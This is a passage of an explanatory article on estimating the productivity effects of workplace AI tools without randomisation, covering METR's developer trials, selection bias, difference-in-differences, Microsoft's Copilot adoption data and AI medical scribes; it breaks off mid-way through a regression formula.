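# Quasi-experimental evaluation of workplace AI tools

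## Why employers often cannot randomise, and what a comparison group has to supply

Quasi-experimental evaluation estimates the effect of something that was not randomly assigned. For AI tools at work, it can address how much a coding assistant adds to programmers' output, or how much time a doctor saves with an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinician's note. The evidence usually comes from the ordinary records of a company or hospital, where some workers used the tool and others did not, or the same workers had it in some months but not in others. The researcher has to use those records to build a comparison group of workers, or periods of work, whose outcomes can be used to estimate what the tool's users would have done without it.

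A randomised controlled trial, which software companies call an A/B test, avoids most of the difficulty. A random draw decides who gets the tool, so the two groups start out alike on average in skill, enthusiasm and everything else. A later difference too large to be due to chance must then come from the tool. Researchers have run such trials of workplace AI, but the spread of the tools has made this harder.

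### Obstacles to a trial

Often the tool is already in general use before anyone tries to measure its value. The employer could still take it away from a random half of the staff, but that would disrupt their work. It would also measure the effect of losing a tool instead of the benefit of having one, an objection that *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) raises in Microsoft's case. The two can differ a good deal. A programmer who has spent a year arranging projects and habits around an assistant will probably do worse in the first month without it than one who never had it.

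Workers also share what they produce. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run, or were running, experiments on how access to AI changes people's performance. The interviewees described spillovers, in which people with the tool pass on its benefits through joint work and shared tricks, and contamination, in which people in the control group use an AI system themselves. Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial, as one interviewee pointed out, probably cannot get the drug. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomisation to how people interact, which in an office tends to mean randomising teams rather than individuals. A company has far fewer teams than workers, so the estimate becomes much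 less precise.

The tool may also change during the trial. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a model was refusing more requests than it had when planning began, and could no longer get the earlier version.

Some workers are also unwilling to give up AI tools. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR treats that figure as weak evidence because it had to estimate the salaries and the answers varied enormously. Its experiments give firmer evidence of this reluctance.

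### METR's two developer trials

The first trial is now history, since it tested the tools of February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for each task a simulated coin flip then allowed or forbade AI. The measure was

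change in task time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so that a negative number means faster work. It came out at +19%: tasks took longer with AI. The developers had forecast a saving of 24%, and after finishing they still believed that AI had saved them 20%.

That gap of about 40 percentage points is a reason to distrust the simplest substitute for a trial, which is to ask people how much the tool helps. (In METR's 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast.) The 19% estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of +2% to +39%, and it describes one small group of experts working on code they knew very well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the trial, assuming that effects differ between populations as much as they do in medical and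 economic trials, and found that repeat trials could give anything from −55% to +193%.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that it had produced an unreliable signal. The data that METR (2026) released cover 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. As before, developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it. The change in task time was −18% among the ten returning developers, with an interval from −38% to +9%, and −4% among the newcomers, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates suggest faster work, but both intervals include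 zero.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain, because the people and tasks with most to gain were being left out. More developers than before declined to take part, since they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without: "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Time savings of 90% on such tasks therefore never entered the data. Randomisation still made the comparison fair at the outset for the tasks developers submitted, but the average covered only tasks they were willing to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept some people and tasks out for reasons unrelated to AI.

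Other problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest of these tasks, work without AI looks quicker than it is. Developers who ran agents (AI tools that carry out many steps by themselves) often did something unrelated while they waited, and then had trouble saying how long the first task had taken.

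The size of the missing gain is hard to estimate. METR notes that the withholding affected a minority of developers and of tasks, which limits the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the released data and found a time saving of 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the biggest gainers in the sample, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to produce a high estimate, but the true saving could be higher than 20%. The calculation uses effects from tasks that people were willing to submit, and these may not include any comparable to a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2.

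METR listed several possible solutions, including shorter and better-paid experiments. It also considered randomising whole developers instead of single tasks, which would stop people from withholding tasks but put off even more of those who refuse to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a later pilot that gave every participant AI and randomised only the model, either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants spent up to eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to go without AI, which removes the main reason to refuse. However, the result only compares one model with another, so an employer cannot use it to work out what AI adds in total.

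### The counterfactual and selection bias

An employer who cannot randomise still has records, and the trouble begins with the most natural way to read them. Suppose a company offers its programmers a coding assistant. Some start using it, and these are the adopters. The non-adopters could have used it and have not. The company counts pull requests (PRs), the packaged code changes that programmers submit for review, and finds these weekly averages per person:

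| | Before the tool | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Non-adopters | 7 | 8 | +1 |
| Gap | 3 | 4 | +1 |

Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the later period alone gives an estimated effect of 4 PRs a week, while comparing only the adopters' output before and after adoption gives 2.

Both figures leave out the number that matters, which is how many PRs the adopters would have completed in the later period without the assistant. This is the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because the same people cannot use the tool and do without it in the same week. The effect on adopters is the outcome they had, 12, minus the counterfactual. (Statisticians call it the average treatment effect on the treated.)

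The later gap between the groups is the adopters' output with the tool minus the non-adopters' output without it. Add the adopters' counterfactual output to that expression and subtract it again, and the gap falls into two parts:

observed gap = (adopters with the tool − adopters without it) + (adopters without it − non-adopters without it)

or, in words,

observed gap = effect on adopters + selection bias.

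Selection bias is the part of the difference that would exist without the tool. The difference of 4 always equals the tool's effect plus selection bias, but the data alone cannot show how large each part is. Adopters may be more skilled or work on teams with smaller tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also lists differences in motivation and reorganisations that coincide with the tool's arrival. Random assignment makes selection bias zero on average, which is the reason to run a trial.

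### Difference-in-differences

The months before the tool arrived, the baseline period, offer a way to divide the gap. Adopters already completed 3 more PRs a week than non-adopters when nobody had the assistant, so the tool cannot have caused that difference. Difference-in-differences takes the change among adopters and subtracts the change among the comparison group over the same period:

(12 − 10) − (8 − 7) = 1.

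The estimate equals the effect on adopters if adopters and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption called parallel trends. The non-adopters gained 1 PR, so under this assumption the adopters would also have gained 1, giving a counterfactual of 11. The effect is then 12 − 11 = 1, and the selection bias is 11 − 8 = 3, the same as the gap before the tool arrived. Of the adopters' rise of 2, the tool caused 1, and the other 1 would have happened anyway, perhaps because a busy season began.

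The parallel trends assumption allows the two groups to differ in level by any amount, but it requires that, without the tool, their outcomes would have changed in the same direction and at the same pace. There is reason to doubt this, because the people who take up a new tool may be the ones who were already improving. The assistant had no effect if the adopters would have reached 12 without it, but added 2 if they would have stalled at 10. The four averages in the table are the same in all of these cases.

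The estimate also depends on whether growth is measured in PRs or as a proportion. The non-adopters' output rose by 1 PR, or one seventh. If output at this company grows proportionally, the adopters would have gone from 10 to about 11.4 without the tool, and the estimated effect falls from 1 PR to about 0.6. Researchers who analyse the logarithm of PRs assume proportional growth, sometimes without saying so.

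The shared work that spoils trials also spoils this calculation. Suppose half of the non-adopters' extra PRs came from code that adopters wrote with the assistant and passed along. Without the tool, the non-adopters would have risen by only 0.5, so the counterfactual for adopters drops to 10.5 and the true effect is 1.5. Shared work can also make the estimate too high. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. If reviewing the adopters' code reduced the non-adopters' output by half a PR a week, they would otherwise have reached 8.5. The adopters would then have reached 11.5 without the assistant, so it added only 0.5.

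An evaluation also has to define "without the tool", since people who lack one AI tool may well have another. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which examines open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, acknowledges that its comparison projects may have used other AI assistants all along. Its estimates therefore measure Cursor's effect relative to current practice, in which such tools are common. Even if such a comparison finds a small effect, AI as a whole may have a large one.

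The estimate applies only to adopters. If people take up a tool because it suits their work, non-adopters would gain less than 1 PR from it, and a company that made the assistant compulsory would see a smaller average gain than the estimate. The estimate is the right quantity for deciding whether to keep paying for existing users.

### What the outcome measures count

A PR is only roughly a unit of work, although the example has treated it as one so far. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers with AI may split the same job into more PRs, and that AI may produce longer code that does nothing extra, which would raise lines of code as well. Partly for this reason, their own trials timed tasks that developers had defined in advance.

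A constant flaw in a measure does little harm to a difference-in-differences estimate. Programmers who always submit small PRs did so before the tool arrived, so subtracting their earlier output removes the effect of that habit. But the estimate is biased if the tool changes how much work goes into each unit counted. If the assistant led adopters to split 11 PRs' worth of work into 12, the estimated effect would be 1 extra PR with no extra work done, even if parallel trends held.

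Writing more code may also not lead to more software reaching people outside the company. Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding productivity did not fully carry through to software output, and MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports on research in which developers with AI wrote much more code without releasing as much new software. The value produced can also grow much less than the amount of code. When Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, Thomas Kwa, in a July 2026 note listed in METR's *Notas de investigación*, argued from standard economic assumptions that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive. That lower bound is a large gain, but only a fraction of the eightfold increase in code.

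A common measure for AI scribes is the minutes a clinician spends on notes, which the medical record system can log. This is better than counting lines of code in that it measures time directly. But the minutes can fall because the clinician checks the draft less carefully or makes corrections on another screen, and less time on notes does not by itself mean that the clinician sees more patients or goes home earlier.

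### Ways to fill in the missing number

In the invented company, the estimate of the assistant's effect depends on the 11, the output that adopters would have had without it, and researchers can estimate that number in several ways. They can compare the same workers' months with the tool to earlier months, or their weeks of heavy use to weeks of light use. When nearly everyone has adopted, they can sort workers into cohorts by amount of use and compare heavy users, such as the top tenth, with light ones. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) is a regression that compares workers' later output while adjusting for their starting output. Matching pairs each adopter with a non-adopter who looked similar beforehand, often using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a worker with given characteristics adopts the tool. With monthly data, researchers can follow workers from before to after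 the month they adopt and compare them with workers who have not yet adopted. Where a rollout schedule or a shortage of licences decided who got the tool, access may have had little to do with a worker's skill or keenness. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies waste this opportunity, since they often cannot give a new tool to everybody at once anyway.

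## Who takes up AI tools at work

The error in each of these comparisons depends on who adopts the tool, and at first very few people may. At Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, about 4% of engineers actively used a new coding tool in its first month, according to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025). At a Chinese medical-device firm described in *When Less Is More* (2026), 14.8% of employees had tried the company's AI assistant by the end of March 2025, and 59.1% had by the end of June, after the firm had made its use compulsory. Even 18 months after their employer bought AI tools, only about half of engineers in the firms that Chen and Stratton studied had started using them, according to *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026). Groups of adopters like these are unlikely to be random samples of the staff.

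### First use at Microsoft

The most detailed record of who adopts AI tools comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed the company's software engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026 to see who would try Copilot CLI, a GitHub agent that takes typed instructions in a terminal, then edits code and runs commands by itself. They combined personnel records with telemetry (automatic logs of who used which tool on which day), so they could see everyone who was able to adopt the tool. Studies of public code have to treat any developer who leaves no trace of AI as a non-adopter. The researchers excluded engineers who had access to Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before January.

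Their model treats every week as a new chance to start. An engineer who has not yet used the tool contributes one row of data per week, marked 1 if they open it that week and 0 if they do not. After the first 1 the engineer leaves the data, since nobody can try a tool for the first time twice. A logistic regression then fits

log odds of first use this week = week effect + division effect + engineer's record before January + colleagues' use in the past 14 days.

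The odds are the probability of starting divided by the probability of not starting. The week and division fixed effects are separate intercepts for each week and each large division. They remove the effect of anything that influenced all engineers in the same week, such as a holiday, and anything that made a whole division quicker to adopt the tool. A second regression covers only engineers who had tried the tool and predicts who kept using it, defined as using it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

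| Engineer's situation | Compared with | Odds of trying it | Odds of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of colleagues under the same manager's manager use it | None do | +216% | +66% |
| Own manager uses it | Manager does not | +82% | +22% |
| Used Copilot in the code editor on more than 60 days in the previous 13 weeks | Never used it there | +83% | −12% to −15% at all levels of use |
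| Created two or more PRs a week before January | Created none | +34% | +31% |
| One grade above mid-level | Mid-level | about +22% | close to zero |

Percentage changes in odds can sound larger or smaller than they are. Suppose 2% of engineers with no colleagues on the tool start using it in a given week. For engineers surrounded by users, odds 216% higher would bring that to about 6%. For those who differ from the first group only in having been productive coders, odds 34% higher would bring it to 2.7%. If these rates stayed constant for 16 weeks, 28% of the first group would have tried the tool, compared with 63% of the second and 35% of the third.

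Uptake of the tool depended less on rank than on colleagues. Compared with mid-level engineers, the two most junior grades had 13% and 14% lower odds of taking it up, and managers showed no detectable difference. Length of service made almost no difference, although engineers in their first year were slightly quicker to try the tool.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot tell whether people copied their coworkers or whether similar people tend to work together. Either way, adopters cluster in particular teams, so an evaluation would mix up the effect of the tool with the effects of anything else that happened to those teams, such as a product launch. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, though this seems a smaller worry for a study of who opened a program than for one of how much it helped.

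Engineers who had already used Copilot in the editor were more likely to try the new tool but less likely to keep using it. The researchers suggest that these engineers were open to AI but had a familiar alternative to go back to. Engineers with high earlier output were more likely both to try the tool and to keep using it. An evaluator who counts only regular users as adopters will therefore get a group with higher past output than if they had counted everyone who tried the tool.

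### How far ahead adopters already were

Workers who take up an AI tool may already produce more than those who don't. In an example from Andrew McAfee's *AI Revolution, Meet the Credibility Revolution*, a retailer offered its software engineers a coding assistant in the second half of 2024. Those who took it up went on to submit and complete over 40% more pull requests than those who did not, but they had been well ahead before the assistant arrived. McAfee's firm, Workhelix, estimated what the adopters would have produced without the assistant and put the gain at about 12%.

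If non-adopters produced 100 units of output, adopters produced 140. A gain of 12% implies that adopters would have produced 125 without the assistant, so the tool accounts for 15 of the 40 extra units and selection bias for 25. This split is rough, because both percentages are approximate and McAfee does not explain how Workhelix built the counterfactual. Workhelix also sells such analyses, so it benefits from reporting a large correction. The evidence that adopters already produced more is firmer than the 12% estimate, because it comes from a simple count of earlier pull requests.

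In other data too, workers who adopt AI tools tend to be those who were already more productive or better paid. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a software company where management had set a target of doubling productivity, and found that early adopters had much higher prior output. Danish workers who took up ChatGPT had been earning more before it existed. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) also found that companies that adopted GitHub Copilot early were hiring more workers each month before its launch.

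Differences in who takes up AI may persist even when employers supply the tools. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees and linked their answers to administrative records. Increases in AI use were associated with more education and more complex jobs, and the pattern was very similar whether or not the employer had introduced the worker's main tool.

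### Four kinds of selection

Difference-in-differences subtracts adopters' head start in output, but whether parallel trends holds depends on why people adopted. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) derives the general condition. If people decide based on certain facts about themselves, and the researcher does not know exactly how they weigh those facts, parallel trends is guaranteed only if the facts do not predict how much a person's output would have changed without the tool. Skill can meet this condition, but a recent slump usually does not, because it predicts a change in output.

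The table below applies this to an invented case in which the tool always adds 1 PR a week for adopters, and non-adopters complete 10 a week throughout. The "later gap" is the difference in weekly PRs between the two groups after adoption.

| Who adopts | Before | After, without the tool | After, with the tool | Later gap | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled workers | 13 | 13 | 14 | +4 | +1 |
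| Struggling workers | 7 | 7 | 8 | −2 | +1 |
| Workers already improving | 10 | 12 | 13 | +3 | +3 |
| Workers coming off a busy spell | 13 | 10 | 11 | +1 | −2 |
| Workers coming out of a slump | 7 | 10 | 11 | +1 | +4 |
| Workers starting a motivated spell | 10 | 12 | 13 | +3 | +3 |
| Workers who expect to gain most | 10 | 10 | 11 | +1 | +1 |

**Selection on a stable level** covers the top two rows of the table. It biases the later gap upwards when skilled people adopt and downwards when struggling people do, and in the table the downward bias is large enough to make a useful tool look harmful. Difference-in-differences removes the bias in both cases. Weaker workers do sometimes take up a tool more readily. Heavy users at Tata 1mg had a lower baseline than light users. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which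 gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant but let them decide whether to use its suggestions, and high performers used it less.

**Selection on a trend** is harder to deal with. If adopters were already improving, both estimates are too high, and the error grows the longer the study runs, so the tool's benefit appears to increase over time. If people adopt the tool hoping to stop a decline in their output, both estimates are too low.

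*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two years of logs from 400 developers who used an AI assistant made by the software company JetBrains with logs from 400 who never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by 587 each month among users and by 75 among non-users. The researchers present this as a pattern and not as the effect of AI, which is wise because the way they chose the groups could explain part of the difference. Users had to have opened the assistant every month from April to October 2024, but the growth figure covers the period from October 2022, so it may include growth from before they adopted the assistant. Non-users needed only some activity in October 2022 and October 2024. A developer who wrote no code for most of the summer of 2024 could therefore count as a non-user but not as a user, and that alone would make the users' trend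 look better.

A European survey also suggests that people in changing jobs are more likely to adopt AI tools. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Adopters were 13 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar non-adopters to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. Henseke then replaced each worker's actual adoption with the adoption predicted from their type of occupation and their country's general level of AI use, and found no clear effect on tasks. This test compared only 344 groups of workers and could have missed a modest effect, but the result is what one would expect if many of these jobs were changing anyway.

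**Selection on a temporary state** can bias difference-in-differences in either direction, depending on when the state occurs. A busy spell in the baseline period makes the starting point too high, and the return to normal then hides the benefit of the tool. A slump in the baseline period makes the tool look more beneficial than it is. The same problem is familiar to economists from job-training programmes, which people may join because their earnings have just fallen, when those earnings would have partly recovered without any training.

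A doctor who takes up an AI scribe when overwhelmed by paperwork is in the same position. Suppose the doctor normally spends 70 minutes a day on notes, but spent 90 in the month before asking for the scribe. If the backlog clears by itself, a scribe that does nothing will still appear to save 20 minutes a day. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. Ghanem and colleagues show that parallel trends holds under this kind of selection only if such deviations do not fade on average, which is seldom plausible for a backlog or a deadline.

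A temporary rise in motivation biases the estimate of an AI tool's effect when it begins as a worker adopts the tool. Someone who resolves in January to get more done may install an assistant and also work longer hours. The estimate is too high while the resolution lasts and becomes more accurate once it fades, and this decline could be mistaken for the tool's novelty wearing off.

### Selection on expected gain

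Some people adopt a tool because they expect it to help them more than it would help others. This does not necessarily bias the estimated effect on adopters. In the last row of the table, adopters and non-adopters would have had the same output without the tool, so both methods correctly estimate a gain of 1 PR. The estimate is biased only if the people with the most to gain also differ in their starting level or trend of output, as they would if those expecting a surge of suitable work adopted first.

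An effect measured among adopters may not hold for everyone else. Suppose an AI assistant would give 40 of a company's 100 programmers 3 extra PRs a week each, and the other 60 half an extra PR each. The 40 adopt it, and a sound study finds an effect of 3 PRs a week. A manager who then makes the tool compulsory, expecting 300 extra PRs a week in total, will get 150. The adopters were already producing 120 of those, so the requirement adds only 30.

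People can sort themselves this way only if they know what they would gain. McAfee argues that early use by skilled engineers is a sign that the tool works, because experienced professionals rarely bother with useless ones. But the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI would speed them up. The Microsoft figures also suggest that people often start because their colleagues have, which may have little to do with how well the tool suits their work. People who keep using the tool have had a chance to find out whether it helps them, so regular use is probably more closely related to gain than merely having tried it.

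The effect on adopters can also be smaller than the effect on non-adopters would be. Imas notes that controlled studies mostly find the largest gains among less experienced workers, while the people who choose to use AI tend to be more skilled and better paid. If less experienced workers hold back because nobody has trained them, getting them to use AI could raise the average gain. At Alibaba, agents' use of the assistant matched its benefits better. Weaker performers gained most from it, while among the top fifth, customer ratings fell and more customers came back within three days with the same problem. Pressing the top performers to use it more could well have made the service worse.

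### Measures of motivation

Motivation is rarely measured directly, although people often use it to explain gaps between adopters and non-adopters. Telemetry and personnel records contain no measure of it. The closest measure in the Microsoft study is earlier use of Copilot, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat as a sign of openness to AI tools.

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, provide one of the few direct measures of motivation at work, from a 2025 survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea. More motivated workers were 6 percentage points more likely to use AI (standard error 2 points), after adjusting for age, education, occupation and other characteristics. Each extra ten hours of work a week was associated with a further 2.3 points. Many of the workers had already adopted AI when they described their motivation, so using it may have made some of them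 more motivated.

A difference of 6 points would not explain much of a gap like the retailer's. Suppose that half of all workers are motivated, that about half of all workers adopt, and that motivated people produce 20% more. Motivated workers would then make up about 53% of adopters and 47% of non-adopters, so adopters would produce only about 1% more on average. Motivation would matter more if a better measure of it showed a stronger link with adoption, or if the most driven people outproduced others by far more than 20%.

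Arntz and colleagues avoid the timing problem by using characteristics measured in 2019, before generative AI spread, but they measured personality, not motivation. People who scored higher on openness or extraversion were about 2.5 points more likely to have increased their use of AI by 2024. Conscientiousness, probably the trait closest to diligence, had no systematic relationship with increased use. Neither survey tracked motivation from month to month, so neither can show whether people tend to adopt AI at the start of an unusually energetic spell.

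## Workers compared with their own record at other times

An evaluator can compare adopters only with their own work in other periods, so that stable differences in skill, role or seniority between adopters and other workers cannot affect the result. The evaluator then has to assume that those periods show what the same workers would have done without the tool.

### Before and after

A before-and-after comparison subtracts workers' average outcome before the tool arrived from their average afterwards:

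observed change = effect on adopters + change that would have happened anyway.

Adopters at the invented company went from 10 PRs a week to 12, but if parallel trends holds, the assistant caused only one of the two extra PRs. An evaluator with no data on non-adopters could not tell how much of the rise the assistant caused.

Engineers at Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy, built their own AI assistant, DeputyDev. It automatically reviews every pull request (PR), commenting on bugs, security problems and style, and it writes code on request inside the editor, as Cursor does. *Intuition to Evidence* covers 300 engineers from September 2024 to August 2025 and compares the first six months with the last six. The average time a PR took to get through the whole process (its cycle time) fell 34%, from 150.5 hours to 99.6. Time in review fell 30%, from 128.8 hours to 90.5. The drop in cycle time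 is larger than chance would readily produce (p = 0.0018), so something at the company probably changed, but it is much less clear that AI was the cause.

Tata 1mg had switched on the AI reviewer for all its repositories in September 2024, so the baseline period already included AI review. Only the code generator was new in March 2025. The comparison therefore measures, at most, the effect of adding the generator, not the effect of AI review. A code generator is an odd explanation for faster reviews. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents. Engineers also took up the generator slowly, and use did not peak until the sixth month, at 83%. If half of the PRs in those six months came from its users, and only their PRs sped up, those PRs would have had to finish about 100 hours sooner, a fall of two thirds, to account for the overall drop.

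*Intuition to Evidence* also says that the improvement followed "process optimization interventions". An earlier test at the same company suggests that a change of procedure could easily move an average like this one. In *DeputyDev*, Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025) divided PRs in August 2024 between AI review and two control groups without it. Average review time was 198 hours with AI, and 240 and 278 hours in the control groups, but the median in every group was under one hour, so a few PRs that stayed open for very long must have accounted for most of the averages. Even the two control groups, which the company treated identically, differed by 39 hours. If managers began clearing out neglected PRs in the spring of 2025, that alone could have cut the average by tens of hours.

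Khare and colleagues also report that PRs took 6.2 days (about 149 hours) to close before the company had the tool, almost exactly the average for the first six months with AI review. The two studies may define the measure differently. If they define it the same way, a before-and-after comparison shows no benefit from the AI reviewer, although the controlled test showed a benefit of 17% to 29%.

*Intuition to Evidence* does not make clear whose PRs its headline figures describe. It reports the fall from 150.5 to 99.6 hours under "Cohort 1". In one passage, "Cohort 1" and "Cohort 2" are the two half-years, but in another they are the 30 heaviest and 30 lightest users.

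### A check on who the users were

A before-and-after study is more informative if it also follows people who did not adopt the tool. Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues did this in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (2025), a study of NAV, Norway's labour and welfare agency, where about 100 developers volunteered for Copilot licences in September 2023. The researchers collected two years of commits (saved code changes) from 25 Copilot users and 14 non-users who had agreed to share their GitHub usernames.

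Before any of them had Copilot, the users already committed more than twice as often as non-users and added about 188 lines of code a week, compared with 80. In the year after Copilot's introduction, users added about 200 lines a week and non-users about 70. Users were already ahead by 108 lines before Copilot, so attributing the later difference of 130 lines to the tool would overstate its effect. Comparing users with their own past gives a gain of 12 lines, and subtracting the non-users' decline of 10 raises the estimate to 22. None of the changes in users' commit activity was statistically significant.

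This is good evidence of selection but weak evidence about Copilot's effect. With only 25 users, whose output varied a great deal from week to week, the study could easily have missed a gain of 10%. It counted only commits to the agency's public repositories. The "after" period also began when the agency introduced Copilot, so it includes weeks when later adopters weren't yet using it. Users thought Copilot had either raised their productivity or not changed it, although many were committing less code than before.

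### When "after" begins

The result can also depend on how long after adoption the evaluator measures it. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) describes a Massachusetts health system that offered primary care clinicians a service in which AI drafted each note and a human scribe finished it. Of 181 eligible clinicians, 66 signed up. Ten days after they started, their work outside office hours was 32% higher than before, but by day 50 it was 42% lower.

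Clinicians had to learn the system, so the early figure is probably a poor guide to its lasting value. But other measures changed at different times. By day 10, the odds that a note stayed open for two business days or more had already fallen by about two thirds. An evaluator who stopped then could have judged the service a success or a failure, depending on the outcome chosen. A longer study avoids this problem, but it allows more time for a new season, a reorganisation or a staffing change to affect the result.

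### Regression to the mean

Regression to the mean can make an AI scribe look helpful when it has no effect, as when a doctor's backlog would have cleared without it. A short calculation gives the size of this false benefit.

Suppose a hospital measures each clinician's daily minutes on notes in two successive months, and nobody has a scribe in either. The average and the variance are the same in both months, and the correlation between a clinician's two scores is r. The straight line that best predicts the later score from the earlier one has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the earlier score. With equal variances, that slope is simply r. The line passes through the average in both months, so

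expected later score = mean + r × (earlier score − mean).

When the correlation r between one month's scores and the next is less than 1, people who were far from the average are expected to move closer to it. Each score can be divided into a lasting part, such as a habit of writing long notes, and a temporary part, such as the effect of a week of complicated patients. If the temporary parts are unrelated from month to month, r is the share of the variance that is lasting. On average, the same share of a clinician's distance from the average is lasting, and only that part remains the next month.

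Suppose clinicians average 60 minutes a day on notes, the correlation (r) between a clinician's times in consecutive months is 0.7, and the hospital gives scribes to a group who averaged 80 minutes last month. Without scribes, the group's expected average this month is 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 74 minutes. A before-and-after comparison would therefore show a saving of 6 minutes a day if the scribes had no effect, and 16 if they actually saved 10.

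A longer baseline reduces the error because temporary fluctuations partly cancel out. If the hospital selects people who were 20 minutes above average over three months instead of one, the slope rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/3), or 0.875, and the false saving shrinks to 2.5 minutes. The hospital could also select people on their March figures and use February as the baseline, which removes the false saving because their expected February score is also 74. These corrections work less well when backlogs are real, because those can last several months, and when clinicians volunteer, because nobody knows which bad month prompted them.

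The error arises only when temporary deviations influence who gets the tool. It is unlikely to explain the Tata 1mg figures if they cover all the engineers. In the Massachusetts study, the volunteers had larger patient lists than their colleagues (an average of 691 patients, compared with 544). A large list is a lasting burden, so it does not by itself produce regression to the mean. But if some of the 66 volunteers signed up because their evenings had recently become unbearable, part of the 42% improvement would have happened without the service.

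### Comparing heavy weeks with light weeks

Once a tool has been in use for a long time, there may be no useful "before" left. An evaluator can still use the fact that people rely on it more in some weeks than in others. Invented figures for two engineers, each observed for ten weeks, show why the comparison should stay within each person:

| | Weeks of heavy use | Weeks of light use | Difference |
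|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 8 weeks, 6 PRs each | 2 weeks, 5 PRs each | +20% |
| Engineer B | 2 weeks, 2.4 PRs each on average | 8 weeks, 2 PRs each | +20% |
| Both together | 5.3 PRs on average | 2.6 PRs on average | +103% |

Each engineer completes 20% more PRs in heavy weeks. Pooling the weeks gives a difference of 103%, because most of the heavy weeks belong to the more productive engineer.

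Worker fixed effects remove that distortion. The regression gives every worker a separate intercept for their usual output and tests whether output is above that level in weeks of heavier use. It no longer matters that Engineer A is better, more senior or on a team with smaller tasks, as long as these things don't change. Week fixed effects, as in the study of who took up Copilot CLI, remove whatever affected everyone in the same week. Workers whose use never varies add nothing to the estimate because they have no weeks of heavier and lighter use to compare.

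METR's trials also compared developers with themselves, but there a random draw decided which tasks could involve AI. In company records, the worker decides.

### Copilot use at Microsoft in 2025

The largest study of this kind is by Heilman and colleagues, who followed 16,223 software engineers in Microsoft's Cloud+AI organisation for 43 weeks, from February to December 2025. They counted each engineer's interactions with GitHub Copilot in the code editor every week, including suggestions shown, suggestions accepted and prompts typed. No interactions made a zero-use week, 1 to 41 a low week, 42 to 164 a moderate week, and 165 or more a high week. Their model is

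ln E[PRsᵢₜ] = αᵢ + δₜ + β₁Codingᵢₜ + β₂Browserᵢₜ + β₃Lowᵢₜ + β₄Moderateᵢₜ + β₅Highᵢₜ.

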